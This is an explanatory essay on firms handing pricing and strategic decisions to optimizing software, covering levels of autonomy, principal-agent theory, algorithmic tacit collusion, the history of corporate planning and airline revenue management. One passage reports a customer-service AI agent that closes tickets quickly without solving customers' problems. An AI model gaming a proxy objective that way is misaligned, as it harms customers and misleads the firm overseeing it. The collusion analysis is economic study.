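# What happens when firms hand strategic decisions to optimizing systems

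## What it means for a firm to delegate a strategic decision

Companies have used software to help make decisions for decades. Airlines and hotels were early users, with programs that adjust prices as seats and rooms fill up, and online sellers and petrol stations followed. Most of these programs are optimizing systems, which search the available actions for the one that scores highest on a stated objective. They may use a fixed formula, a model trained on past data or, more recently, a language-model agent, which is a large language model that uses tools and memory to pursue a goal over many steps. A firm delegates a decision when it lets such a system make all or part of a decision that a manager would otherwise have made.

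A strategic decision shapes what a firm sells, at what price, in which markets and with what resources, and the right choice depends on how rivals will respond. For a chain of clothing shops, whether to open in a new town is a strategic decision, because the chain would commit rent and stock for years and the shop across the street may cut its prices or close. When to reorder winter coats is an operational decision. It depends on how fast coats sell and how long deliveries take, and very little on what competitors do.

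Pricing is harder to classify. Each change is small and easily reversed, as in reordering, but whether a £10 cut is profitable depends largely on whether the shop across the street matches it. Competition authorities treat pricing as strategic for this reason, and the OECD's *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (2025) lists it among the strategic decisions that firms may hand over in full to an outside software provider.

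### Four degrees of delegation

A firm can hand over more or less of the coat price:

1. The system informs. It shows the pricing manager what rivals charge and how sales are going, and she works out the price.
2. The system recommends. It proposes £58, and nothing changes until she accepts.
3. The system acts unless overruled. The price becomes £58 at six in the morning if she has not stopped it.
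4. The system acts alone. She can read the logs afterwards and switch it off, but she has no part in any single price.

Engineers have drawn up scales like this since Sheridan and Verplank defined ten levels of automation for undersea vehicles. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the later history of those levels. For AI agents, Feng and colleagues proposed five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), each named after the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The agent contacts an approver only when it fails, reaches a high-risk step or needs permission. An observer can read activity logs and use an emergency off switch.

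The largest change comes when a system goes from recommending decisions to acting unless overruled, because the default changes. If the manager is on holiday, the old price stays in place under the first arrangement, and the new price takes effect under the second. Even when the system only recommends, a manager who accepts four hundred recommendations every morning has kept the decision in name only. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless approvals" as an open design problem for their approver level.

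A firm can delegate different decisions to different degrees. The clothing chain might let software reorder coats on its own, have it recommend prices, and use it only for maps and forecasts when choosing a site. *Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority*, by Duet for the World Economic Forum, describes two examples of the most extensive delegation. In these experiments, AI agents manage a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco and handle prices, stock and hiring themselves.

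### The principal-agent problem when the agent is software

Economists call the party who delegates the "principal" and the party who acts on its behalf the "agent". In the standard account, which Jensen and Meckling gave in 1976, delegation has a cost whenever the agent's interests or information differ from the principal's. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) restates the components of this cost as the principal's spending on monitoring, the agent's spending on assurances of good conduct ("bonding"), and the residual loss from decisions that still don't serve the principal.

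If the pricing manager's bonus depends on sales, she will discount too much. The owners can audit her discounts, tie the bonus to profit instead, or dismiss her. She also has a reputation to protect, and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reminds businesses in *AI and collusion* (2026) that individuals who take part in price-fixing risk a fine, disqualification as a director or a criminal conviction.

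Most of the ways a firm controls a human manager stop working when a program replaces her, because a program draws no wage, has no career and bears no legal liability. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) examines the usual remedies. Performance pay does not motivate a program. A developer could program the software to value money of its own, but the philosopher Matthew Oliver objected that this would build in the conflict of interest that agency law exists to control. Monitoring still helps, though the software may act faster than anyone can check, and it is somewhat circular to ask people to supervise a system that the firm bought because it outperforms people. The firm can penalize the software by switching it off, but this may be expensive once the business depends on it.

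Delegating to software has an advantage, because software does not shirk or build an empire, and this removes the classic source of divergence between a firm and its agent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* identifies two that remain. One is a specification gap, because the firm cannot write down everything it wants. The other is an information gap, because the system may act on sources that the firm never sees and would have distrusted. Kolt adds competence, because an AI agent often does harm by failing at an unfamiliar task rather than through disloyalty, as a human agent does. That was a fair description in early 2025. Agents have since become far more capable, which reduces the competence problem but does not make the firm's instructions more complete.

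Some economists doubt that delegating to an AI system removes self-interest. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) models an AI agent as maximizing the user's payment minus the cost of doing the task, and acknowledges that this partly conflates the agent with the company that provides it. But for a firm that rents its software, the provider may be the right thing to model. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) studies a provider who privately chooses which language model will do the work. A provider paid by the token (the unit of text that a model processes) has little reason to spend effort that the customer cannot see. The paper proposes paying for results instead, and derives the share of the reward at which the provider's best choice switches from one model to another. In tests based on six pairs of models answering mathematics and general academic questions, simple learning rules for the customer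 and provider settled close to the predicted contract.

Those questions have answers that anyone can check. A decision to open a shop may take years to prove right or wrong, so contracts that pay for results will be harder to write for the decisions that matter most. Kolt and the contract theorists disagree less than they seem to, because he is describing the program, which has no stake in the outcome, while they are describing its vendor, which does.

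### Objectives, constraints and proxies

The objective is what the firm tells the system to maximize or achieve. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) defines an objective function as the mathematical specification of that objective. A constraint is a limit that any acceptable action must respect. A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of the goal people care about.

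Suppose the chain sells $100 - p$ coats a week at a price of $p$ pounds, and each coat costs it £20. Weekly profit is then $(p-20)(100-p)$, which peaks at £1,600 when the price is £60. If the firm caps the price at £55, the best the system can do is charge £55 and earn £1,575. Now suppose the firm drops the cap and tells the system to maximize revenue, because sales data arrive hourly and cost data monthly. Revenue, $p(100-p)$, peaks at a price of £50, where profit is only £1,500. The software has correctly maximized revenue, but because revenue is only a proxy for profit, the firm earns £100 a week less than it could.

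The damage in this example is mild because revenue and profit mostly move together. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a case where following the instruction works against the firm's goal. A customer-service agent told to "resolve tickets quickly" closes them without solving the customers' problems.

Missing constraints also cause trouble. Kolt discusses a test, proposed by the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, in which an agent must turn 100,000 dollars into a million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction leaves open whether any platform will do, whether the agent must report back, and whether it may hire other agents. A human employee would infer many of these limits without being told. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare the problem to incomplete contracts, which economists have long regarded as unavoidable because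 no contract covers every case. They add that AI poses a difficulty contracts don't, because training shapes modern systems' behaviour in ways their builders cannot fully inspect. Even when the objective is written down, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing."

### Competitive prices, monopoly prices and collusion

So far the chain has faced only customers. Once rivals respond, two reference prices matter. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) gives the usual definitions for a market with two sellers. The competitive price is the one-shot Nash equilibrium, where neither seller can gain by changing only its own price in a single round. The monopoly price maximizes the sellers' joint profit. Any price above the competitive one is called supracompetitive.

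If the goods are identical and cost the same to make, the competitive price falls to cost, because whoever charges more sells nothing. Where goods differ a little, each seller keeps some customers when it charges more, and the competitive price sits above cost. Many simulations use a market of this second kind from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two sellers each have a unit cost of 1, and seller 1 wins this share of potential customers:

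$$q_1 = \frac{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}$$

The 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy from neither seller. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) reports that the competitive price here is 1.4729 and the monopoly price is 1.9250. The formula then gives each seller a profit of about 0.223 at the competitive price and 0.337 at the monopoly price.

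The sellers would rather both charge 1.9250, but neither can safely do so in a single round. If one cuts its price to about 1.66 while the other stays at 1.9250, its own profit rises to about 0.41 and the other's falls to about 0.20.

Sellers can escape this trap by agreement, but that is explicit collusion, which competition law forbids. In a 2016 case, the CMA found that two sellers of posters had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and had used pricing software to carry it out. Tacit collusion produces similar prices without an agreement and need not involve any communication. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003) explains that when sellers compete repeatedly, each keeps its price high because it expects retaliation if it cuts.

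Their simplest case has two sellers with the same product and the same costs. Together they can earn a monopoly profit of $\pi$ per period, which they split evenly. Let $\delta$, the discount factor, be the value today of one pound earned next period. A seller that keeps to the high price for ever earns

$$\frac{\pi}{2}(1+\delta+\delta^2+\dots)=\frac{\pi}{2(1-\delta)}.$$

A seller that undercuts by a penny takes the whole market once and earns $\pi$. Its rival then drops to the competitive price for good, and both earn nothing after that. Keeping the high price is at least as good when $\pi/(2(1-\delta)) \geq \pi$, or $\delta \geq 1/2$. Undercutting brings in an extra $\pi/2$ now but forfeits $\pi/2$ in every later period. With $\pi$ at £100 and $\delta$ at 0.9, the seller gains £50 by undercutting and loses future profits worth £450. At $\delta = 0.4$ the future loss is worth only £33, so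 the high price can't be sustained.

Collusion is harder to sustain with more sellers. With $n$ sellers the threshold is $1-1/n$, so three sellers need a discount factor of at least 2/3, because each earns a smaller share of the collusive profit and can gain more by undercutting. Calvano and colleagues put the threshold in their own market at about 0.4, below the two-seller threshold of 1/2, because a seller who undercuts there does not win every customer.

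These thresholds are easy to clear. If the discount factor reflects only interest, a value of 1/2 corresponds to an interest rate of 100 percent per period, and shops that reprice weekly face far lower rates. The condition therefore shows that high prices can last, but is a poor guide to whether they will. Sellers still have to notice each other's price cuts, keep new entrants out and arrive at a shared price without discussing it. Ivaldi and colleagues acknowledge that theory is little help in predicting whether a given industry will manage this, or at what price.

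A high price does not prove collusion, because prices can also stay high when software has failed to find a profitable price cut. Calvano and colleagues tested whether simple trial-and-error programs learn to collude unaided. They count high prices as collusion only when a scheme of reward and punishment holds them up. They expect firms to discard software that misses profitable price cuts, so they regard collusion as the real worry for competition policy.

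To compare results across markets, researchers use the profit gain:

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{profit} - \text{competitive profit}}{\text{monopoly profit} - \text{competitive profit}}$$

The profit gain is 0 at the competitive level and 1 when the sellers do as well as a monopolist. If each seller in the market above earns 0.31, the gain is $(0.31-0.223)/(0.337-0.223) = 0.087/0.114$, or about 0.76. Prices have then moved less than 76 percent of the way to the monopoly level, because profit climbs steeply just above the competitive price and flattens out near the monopoly price. The simulations in *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* ended at an average price of 1.6461, which is 12 percent above the competitive price and 38 percent of the way to the monopoly price. Two sellers who both held that price would have a profit gain of about 0.57.

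### How many firms delegate

The best current figures for algorithmic pricing come from a Bank of England survey of over 1,600 firms in the three months to January 2026, reported in *This time it's personal* (Lombardelli and Patel, 2026). Among firms in consumer-facing sectors, 21 percent used algorithms to adjust prices in response to demand, capacity or competitors' prices, and 31 percent expected to do so a year later. These figures reveal little about how much firms delegate, because a firm whose manager approves every change and one whose software acts alone could both truthfully answer yes. Lombardelli and Patel also warn that firms guard their pricing methods closely.

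American evidence is less direct. Firms do not publicly report whether they price with AI, so *Who Uses AI for Pricing?* (Adams, Liu and Miller, 2026), a Kansas City Fed bulletin, counts job advertisements. The share of advertised pricing jobs that call for AI skills rose more than tenfold between 2010 and 2024, and larger firms were more likely to adopt AI pricing. This method misses firms that simply buy the software. In a 2026 survey by the SBE Council, a small-business lobby group, six in ten small firms said they used pricing tools or planned to, but combining the two groups makes the figure weak evidence of actual use.

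Estimates of how many firms use AI of any kind vary so widely that they should be read with caution. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of firms used some AI. They also cite earlier estimates of 88 percent and about 9 percent, and attribute much of the gap to survey design, including who answers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a 2026 working paper from the US Census Bureau, reports that 18 percent of American firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32 percent when larger employers are given more weight. It also finds that 57 percent of the firms using AI did so in three functions or fewer. The Census Bureau had put the share of firms using AI at 5.4 percent in February 2024, but it broadened its AI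 question in November 2025, according to a Federal Reserve note (2026), so part of the rise may come from the new wording.

None of these figures measures how many firms let an AI agent set prices or choose markets without approval. The CMA, which monitors this practice, wrote in March 2026 that the current reality of agentic AI "may be modest", though business interest and investment had surged.

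## Formal corporate planning and its record

The first decisions companies handed to a calculation concerned physical quantities. During the Second World War, scientists for the British and American forces studied questions such as how large a convoy should be. Companies adopted their methods, known as operations research, after the war. In 1947 George Dantzig, a mathematician working for the US Air Force, devised a practical way to solve linear programs. A linear program is a problem of choosing quantities to maximize a weighted sum, such as total profit, within limits on other weighted sums. Oil refiners were early users, and in 1952 Charnes, Cooper and Mellon published a linear program for blending aviation fuel.

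Suppose a small refinery earns £4 on a barrel of regular petrol and £6 on a barrel of premium. It can make 1,000 barrels a day in total and has 500 barrels of a high-octane component. Regular needs 0.2 barrels of the component per barrel and premium needs 0.8. With $x$ barrels of regular and $y$ of premium, the problem is

$$\max\; 4x+6y \quad\text{subject to}\quad x+y\le 1000,\quad 0.2x+0.8y\le 500,\quad x,y\ge 0.$$

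The best plan is 500 barrels of each, which earns £5,000 a day. Making only premium would earn £3,750, because the component runs out after 625 barrels. The solution also shows that one more barrel of the scarce component would add about £3.33 to profit.

Refining suited this method because the chemistry was fixed, the refiner could measure every quantity, and the answer did not depend on how rivals responded. Airlines later used related mathematics to sell seats. The corporate planners of the 1960s wanted a comparable procedure for strategic decisions, which meet none of the conditions that made refining suitable.

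### Ansoff's procedure

Igor Ansoff, a mathematician by training who had worked as a planner at the aircraft maker Lockheed, published *Corporate Strategy* in 1965. He had described the core of his method a year earlier, in a passage that Henry Mintzberg quotes in *Rethinking Strategic Planning* (1994). The planner starts with the firm's objectives, its current position and a supply of candidate strategies. He computes the gap between position and objectives, then tests how much of it each candidate would close. He accepts a candidate that closes the gap, keeps one that closes part of it while he continues the search, and rejects one that does little. The result is a list of strategies that together should bring the firm to its objectives.

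Suppose the clothing chain wants an annual profit of £10 million in five years but forecasts £7 million if it carries on as it is, leaving a gap of £3 million. Opening twelve shops in the north would add £2 million, so the planners keep that idea and look for another. An online shop would add £1.2 million, which closes the gap, so they stop looking.

Ansoff's language of differences and operators matches that of the General Problem Solver, the artificial-intelligence program that Newell, Shaw and Simon built in the late 1950s. As with that program, his procedure is designed to find a good enough option, not necessarily the best one. A different pair of strategies might have earned the chain £5 million, but the planners would find it only if they happened to think of it before settling on another pair. The procedure also doesn't explain where candidate strategies come from, and every figure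 in it is a forecast. Ansoff therefore told firms to plan only as far ahead as they could forecast to within, say, 20 percent.

### The growth-share matrix and PIMS

Large companies set up central staffs to run such procedures every year, and consultants sold them tools. The most famous was the growth share matrix from the Boston Consulting Group (BCG). According to BCG's *What Is the Growth Share Matrix?*, Alan Zakon first sketched the matrix, the firm's founder Bruce Henderson popularized it in a 1970 essay, and about half of the Fortune 500 used it at its height.

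The matrix needs two numbers for each business: the growth rate of its market, and its relative market share, which is its own share divided by that of its largest competitor. The usual dividing lines are 10 percent growth and a relative share of 1. Here is how four of the clothing chain's lines might come out:

| Line | Market growth | Chain's share | Largest rival's share | Relative share | Category |
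|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School uniforms | 2% | 30% | 15% | 2.0 | Cash cow |
| Running clothes | 16% | 24% | 20% | 1.2 | Star |
| Formal-wear rental | 22% | 4% | 20% | 0.2 | Question mark |
| Winter coats | 1% | 6% | 24% | 0.25 | Pet, or "dog" |

Each category implies an action. The chain should take cash out of uniforms and put it into running clothes, decide whether rental can become a star or whether to drop it, and sell, close or reposition coats. *The Product Portfolio*, Henderson's essay for BCG, argues for such a mixture on the grounds that every company needs some products that generate cash and others in which to invest it.

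BCG's *The Growth Share Matrix* (2014) restates the reasoning behind the instructions, which is that a market leader gains a lasting cost advantage from scale and experience, and that leadership is easiest to win while a market is growing. But the matrix doesn't estimate what a pound invested in any of the four lines would earn, or account for how rivals will respond. If the largest seller of running clothes uses the same matrix, it will also invest heavily in running clothes.

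The answer depends on how the planner defines the market. The chain has 6 percent of national coat sales, but in the towns where it has shops it might have 30 percent against a rival's 20. Its relative share is then 1.5, and coats move from dog to cash cow. *Effects of Portfolio Planning Methods on Decision Making* (Armstrong and Brodie, 1994) cites work by Wind and colleagues showing that the matrix's recommendations change with how a firm measures share and growth.

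Evidence that market share brings profit came from a database called PIMS (Profit Impact of Market Strategies). It grew out of an internal project at General Electric in the 1960s, and other companies began contributing figures on their businesses in the 1970s. A member company could enter the market share, growth and investment of one business and receive its "par" return, the return that businesses with similar figures usually earned. In 1975 Buzzell, Gale and Sultan reported from PIMS data that when a business had ten percentage points more market share than another, its pre-tax return on investment was about five points higher on average.

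That is a correlation, and a good product or a capable manager could produce both the share and the profit. Jacobson and Aaker challenged the causal reading in 1985. Hambrick and colleagues had already used PIMS data to show that dogs were the most common category and that many were very profitable, which counts against the tool's advice to get rid of them. BCG itself acknowledged in a 2014 paper that market share is "no longer a direct predictor of sustained performance".

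### General Electric's planners

General Electric made everything from light bulbs to jet engines, and no chief executive could know every business well, so a planning procedure was clearly useful. In the early 1970s the company regrouped its operations into about forty strategic business units, each with its own plan, and worked with the consulting firm McKinsey on a nine-cell version of the matrix. Mintzberg, a management professor at McGill University, calls the result the best-known strategic planning system in America. Jack Welch scrapped it after he became chief executive in 1981. The head of the major appliance group told *Business Week* that he was "grabbing hold" of his business from "an isolated bureaucracy" of planners.

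Planners usually blamed such failures on other people. George Steiner's survey of several hundred mostly large companies had found that planning suffered when top managers did not support it. Mintzberg replies that hardly any management technique ever had more support from the top, and he asks whether planning at General Electric had too much.

Pavel Magdanov (2013), in *Взлет и падение стратегического планирования* ("The Rise and Fall of Strategic Planning"), rejects the claim that large companies abandoned planning, and traces General Electric's methods from the 1940s to 2006. Both accounts can be right if Welch dismantled a central planning system while his managers went on planning in other ways. Welch also changed much else at the company, so its later results cannot show whether the planners had been helping.

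### Mintzberg's three fallacies and Ansoff's reply

Mintzberg's argument applies beyond a single company. He defines planning narrowly, as a formal procedure that breaks strategy-making into explicit steps and produces an integrated set of decisions. He thinks planning in this sense rests on three mistakes.

Mintzberg calls one assumption behind formal planning the fallacy of predetermination. A fixed course of action makes sense only if the firm can control its surroundings, predict them, or count on them to stay the same. Seasonal patterns are predictable, but Mintzberg cites the forecasting researcher Spiros Makridakis, who considered it practically impossible to forecast discontinuities such as a new technology or a jump in prices. Mintzberg also ridicules Ansoff's 20 percent rule, asking how a firm could know how far ahead it can forecast. This objection seems too strong, because a firm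 can check how far ahead its old forecasts stayed within 20 percent of the actual results, though it can't learn from them when the pattern will break.

The fallacy of detachment is the belief that people can make strategy at a distance, from reports. Mintzberg says that the "hard data" in reports arrive late, leave out whatever isn't quantified and lose important details through averaging. He says effective managers rely heavily on gossip and hearsay. His example of detachment is the Battle of Passchendaele in 1917, where the plan did not account for steady rain. According to the account he quotes, no senior officer visited the battlefield in four months, and the army's chief of staff learned only afterwards that he had been sending men through deep mud.

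Mintzberg gives most weight to the fallacy of formalization. Analysis breaks a thing into parts, but a new strategy requires someone to combine parts in a way nobody had listed. In *The Fall and Rise of Strategic Planning*, the *Harvard Business Review* version of the argument, Mintzberg (1994) gives the example of Edwin Land, whose three-year-old daughter asked him in 1943 why she could not immediately see the photograph he had just taken. Within an hour, Land had conceived the Polaroid camera. Mintzberg says no planning diagram contains a box that explains this step. He would keep planners to work out the consequences of strategies that managers already have. He thinks even this is worth doing only where conditions are fairly stable and operations need tight coordination, as at an airline.

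Ansoff had answered an earlier version of the critique in the *Strategic Management Journal* in 1991. He accepted that firms can find strategies by trial and error, but argued that this works when the environment changes slowly. When it changes fast, he argued, a firm that waits to learn from experience learns too late, while one that analyses its options first saves time and avoids expensive mistakes. Researchers can test this disagreement, because Mintzberg expects formal planning to suit stable conditions and Ansoff expects it to be most valuable in turbulent ones.

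### Do firms that plan perform better?

Researchers have studied for decades whether formal planning improves firms' performance, mostly by surveying firms and correlating how much they plan with how well they do. Individual studies conflict, so the best evidence comes from meta-analyses, which pool their results. Boyd (1991), in *Strategic Planning and Financial Performance*, combined 29 samples covering 2,496 organizations and found modest correlations, along with extensive measurement problems. Miller and Cardinal (1994), in *Strategic-Planning and Firm Performance*, pooled 26 studies and concluded that planning improves performance. Capon, Farley and Hulbert (1994), in an article also called *Strategic Planning and Financial Performance*, noted that a recent meta-analysis had omitted their large study of Fortune 500 manufacturers. They followed those firms for longer and again found a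 small positive relationship between planning and performance. Wolf and Floyd (2013), in *Strategic Planning Research*, also describe the relationship as positive but modest.

*Does Strategic Planning Improve Organizational Performance?* (George, Walker and Monster, 2019) gives the clearest estimate of how closely planning and performance are related. It combines 87 correlations from 31 studies of companies and public bodies, with an average sample of 278 organizations. The pooled correlation is 0.229, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.186 to 0.271. Squaring it gives the share of variation that planning and performance have in common, about 5 percent.

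The figure is probably lower for a company's profits. Most of the 31 studies asked the same people both how much they planned and how well they were doing, and effects were 0.164 smaller where the data came from more than one source. The case most relevant here is formal planning in private American firms, judged by financial results, with data from separate sources. Adding up the regression coefficients for that case gives $0.417-0.141-0.164=0.112$, or about 1 percent of the variation. This is a rough estimate because the 0.141 is uncertain. The underlying correlations may also be too high, because journals tend to print positive results. George and colleagues ran two tests for this publication bias, and one of them found it.

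Even a correlation of 0.11 may overstate the effect of planning, because profitable firms can better afford planners. George and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the critiques of planning lack empirical grounding, which is a stronger claim than their data support. They found the strongest link with effectiveness, meaning whether an organization reaches its goals, and a much weaker one with efficiency. That finding is compatible with Mintzberg's critique, since he thinks planning is good for carrying out strategies that a firm already has.

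The largest meta-analysis favours Ansoff's side of this dispute. In *Meta‐analysis of the corporate planning–organizational performance relationship*, Hamann, Halw and Guenther (2023) analysed 183 samples and found larger effects in more uncertain environments. They also found larger effects in manufacturing and in bigger firms, though the pattern depended on how the studies measured planning and performance.

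Managers' opinions are little help in judging whether planning works, because surveys give different results. Wolf and Floyd cite a large survey in which only 11 percent of respondents were satisfied with the results of strategic planning. But in an earlier survey of Fortune 1000 companies, which Armstrong and Brodie cite, almost every respondent thought portfolio planning had done some good.

### An experiment with the matrix

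To test the matrix, Armstrong, Brodie and their colleagues gave an investment problem to 1,015 people on management courses in six countries, mainly New Zealand and the United States, between 1985 and 1990. The participants were told to maximize profit and could fund only one of two projects. One was a new way of making "Digits", a product with a small share of a market that was not growing. It would cost $1.5 million and save $500,000 a year for ten years. The other was an advertising campaign for "Sunbars", the leader in a market growing by 20 percent a year. It would cost $1.8 million and bring in $400,000 in the first year, $300,000 in the second, and $100,000 in each of the next eight.

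Sunbars never earns its money back, even before discounting. At the 12 percent cost of capital in the experiment's materials, Digits is worth about $1.3 million more than it costs, and Sunbars about $0.8 million less. The matrix, however, classifies Digits as a "dog" and Sunbars as a "star".

Of the participants given a textbook description of the matrix, 63.5 percent chose Sunbars, compared with 44.7 percent of a control group given no method and 37.1 percent of those given an explanation of net present value, the calculation just described. Among participants whose notes showed that they had used the matrix, 86.8 percent chose Sunbars, compared with 15.3 percent of those who calculated profits. This second comparison is weaker evidence because participants picked their own method, and the more numerate may have chosen to calculate profits. In a smaller follow-up, 40 people received both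 the matrix and a profit method, and 60 percent of them still chose Sunbars.

The researchers acknowledge that they designed the problem so that the matrix would give the wrong answer, so the experiment cannot show how often it does so in real firms. They say they also tried to construct a case where the matrix would beat a profit calculation, but neither they nor the colleagues they challenged could do it.

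The control group's result is also a problem for Mintzberg. Nearly half of those who relied on their own judgment lost money on a problem that contained all the information they needed, and many said they were backing the better product. A formal procedure made these decisions worse when it rated options by market position and somewhat better when it rated them by profit.

### Which objections apply to software

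Some of Mintzberg's objections are about offices where people do the planning. He quotes the economist W. Arthur Lewis, who wrote that planners resist changing any figure in a finished plan because "altering the whole is too elaborate a job to be done frequently". That was true when staff did thousands of sums by hand, but a computer can solve the refinery's problem again whenever a price changes. Rivalry between planners and line managers and plans that wait two weeks for a board meeting are also problems of such offices. But Mintzberg's point that people put little energy into a strategy they had no part in choosing applies to software too, whenever human managers must act on the result.

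The problem of detachment applies only in part to these systems. Hourly sales data are neither late nor heavily averaged, and a language model can read customers' emails and call transcripts, which planners in 1994 would have called soft information. But the model still has no access to what nobody wrote down. If shop staff know that a rival's manager is about to quit but no one has written it down, the system will plan as if he were staying.

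Any procedure that forecasts from past data has trouble predicting discontinuities, however quickly it runs, and so do people. Mintzberg answers that visionaries sometimes see a change coming, but he doesn't say how many visionaries were wrong.

In 1994 he himself extended his objection about formalization to computers, writing that the promises made for artificial intelligence and expert systems had never materialized in strategy, and that systems would probably never match even an ordinary competent strategist. His argument works against any procedure that chooses from a fixed list, such as the refinery's linear program, which cannot add a third fuel, or the matrix, which cannot add a fifth line of clothing. It is much weaker against a language-model agent, which can propose options that nobody gave it and revise them after seeing results. Judging how good those proposals are requires evidence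 that his argument about boxes on a planning chart does not provide.

A badly chosen objective, though, does as much damage when a program pursues it as when planners do. The matrix uses market position as a proxy for future profit. In the experiment, most of the people who used the matrix followed it and chose Sunbars, the losing project, and software that applied the same rule would have made that choice every time.

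## How forecasting and pricing systems reach a decision

Most software that sets prices or allocates stock repeats the same five steps. It collects data on past sales, forecasts demand, searches for the best action within certain limits, carries it out, and uses the result to update the forecast. Airlines called this cycle yield management and later revenue management.

Airlines have to decide how many seats to sell at low fares. Holidaymakers book early and business travellers, who pay more, book late, so an airline that sells too many cheap seats has to turn business travellers away, and one that sells too few flies with empty seats. American Airlines began research on this problem in the early 1960s, according to *Yield Management at American Airlines* (Smith, Leimkuhler and Darrow, 1992). *Revenue Management*, a history from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, begins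 after Congress deregulated the industry in 1978. New airlines with low costs, such as People Express, could then undercut American. American could not afford to match their fares on every seat, but many of its flights left with empty seats, and carrying one more passenger cost very little.

*Counterfactual Optimal Action Trees (COAT)* (2026) explains that a conventional system of this kind takes a fixed set of fare classes and decides how many seats to allocate to each, but does not choose the fares.

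### Littlewood's rule

The basic calculation comes from Littlewood of the British Overseas Airways Corporation. In 1972 he proposed that airlines should maximize the revenue from each flight instead of the number of passengers (Hawkins and Chen, 2014, *Revenue Management in the Hotel Industry*). For example, a flight might have a discount fare of $150 and a full fare of $400, with all the discount customers booking first.

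Someone asks for a discount seat, and $x$ seats would be left after the sale. If the airline refuses, it earns the full fare on that seat only when full-fare demand, $D$, exceeds $x$. Otherwise the seat flies empty. The airline should therefore sell as long as

$$150 \ge 400\times P(D>x), \quad\text{or}\quad P(D>x)\le \frac{150}{400}=0.375.$$

The system should sell a discount seat only while the discount fare is at least the full fare multiplied by the probability that full-fare demand will exceed the seats left.

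Suppose full-fare demand follows a normal distribution with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 15. The probability that demand is more than 0.32 standard deviations above its average is 0.375, so the cut-off is $50+0.32\times15=54.8$. The airline sells discount seats until 55 seats are left, then reserves those for full-fare customers.

The rule protects more seats for full-fare customers than they are expected to fill because an empty protected seat loses the $150 that a discount customer would have paid, while turning away a full-fare customer to carry a discount one loses $250. On a plane with 120 seats and plenty of discount demand, the rule earns about $28,200 on average. Selling every seat at the discount fare would earn $18,000, and selling only at the full fare would earn about $20,000.

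American's problem was much larger, with thousands of flights and many passengers who changed planes. Smith and colleagues describe how the company split it into three smaller problems. Overbooking meant deciding how many extra tickets to sell because some passengers would not turn up. Discount allocation was the problem that Littlewood's rule solves. Traffic management dealt with connections, where one passenger takes up a seat on two flights and may displace two others. American estimated that the system had brought in $1.4 billion over three years and expected more than $500 million a year afterwards. People who worked on the system reported both figures.

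The system also let American attack competitors by advertising very low fares while limiting how many seats it sold at them. Donald Burr, who ran People Express, said his airline had been profitable "until American came at us with Ultimate Super Savers", after which it was losing $50 million a month. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare quotes him as evidence for the power of revenue management. But People Express had also bought Frontier Airlines, which was losing money, in 1985, so American's software probably wasn't the only cause of the losses.

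### Where each step can fail

An airline's sales data can mislead a pricing system because the airline's own decisions produced them. Fares are higher before a holiday, when planes are full, than in a quiet week, so a simple comparison of fares and sales would suggest that customers prefer to pay more. Charging randomly chosen prices would solve this problem, but *Machine Learning based Framework for Robust Price-Sensitivity Estimation* (2022) warns that airlines may not be able to run such experiments, and gives this as one reason they have relied on complicated hand-written rules for changing prices. Newer methods try to correct for the problem statistically. *Counterfactual Optimal Action Trees (COAT)* reports a live trial, lasting several months, in which an airline used one of these methods to set prices for extras sold alongside the ticket.

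A forecast can also be wrong, but a moderate error costs the airline little here. If full-fare demand averages 60 and the airline still believes it is 50, it will protect 55 seats instead of 65 and lose about $500 of a possible $30,700, or less than 2 percent. The airline makes this decision on thousands of flights, and some of the errors cancel out.

The optimization step can fail when its assumptions are wrong. Littlewood's rule, for example, treats the two groups of customers as separate and ignores how rivals respond. The next step can fail because the company cannot carry out the software's decision or a manager overrules it.

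Updating a forecast with recent sales can make a small error grow. Suppose 10 of the 50 people who would have paid full fare buy an available discount seat instead. The system records full-fare demand of 40, so for the next flight it reserves 45 seats for full-fare customers and sells more at a discount. More full-fare customers then buy discount seats, and the forecast falls again. Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt analysed this "spiral-down effect" in 2006. It is hard to detect from the forecasts alone, because each one matches the latest sales.

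### An airline whose departments fed one system

Littlewood's rule covers two fares, but most flights have many more. Airlines commonly extend it with a rule of thumb called Expected Marginal Seat Revenue. One version combines all the higher fares into a single average fare with one demand forecast, then applies Littlewood's rule. Suppose the flight above also has a $250 fare, with average demand of 40 and a standard deviation of 12. Demand for the two higher fares together averages 90, with a standard deviation of about 19 if the two demands are independent, and the average fare is $333. Since 150/333 is 0.45, the airline protects about 92 seats from customers paying $150.

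The calculation needs the number of seats, a list of fares and a demand forecast. *Organizational Structure and Pricing* (Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues, 2024) studies a large US airline where separate departments for network planning, pricing and revenue management supplied these inputs. The researchers had the airline's internal data and models. They estimated demand from searches as well as sales, so they could account for people who looked at a fare and did not buy.

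An earlier draft of *Organizational Structure and Pricing* reports that the airline's forecasts were persistently biased, that its pricing ignored how the price of one product affects demand for another, and that the teams did not properly account for each other's errors. Correcting only one team's errors made little difference. Suppose, for example, that the pricing team sets fares too low while the forecasters overestimate demand from business travellers. The high forecast leads the airline to hold back cheap seats, which partly makes up for the low fares. If only the forecasters correct their error, the airline will sell more seats at fares that were already too low.

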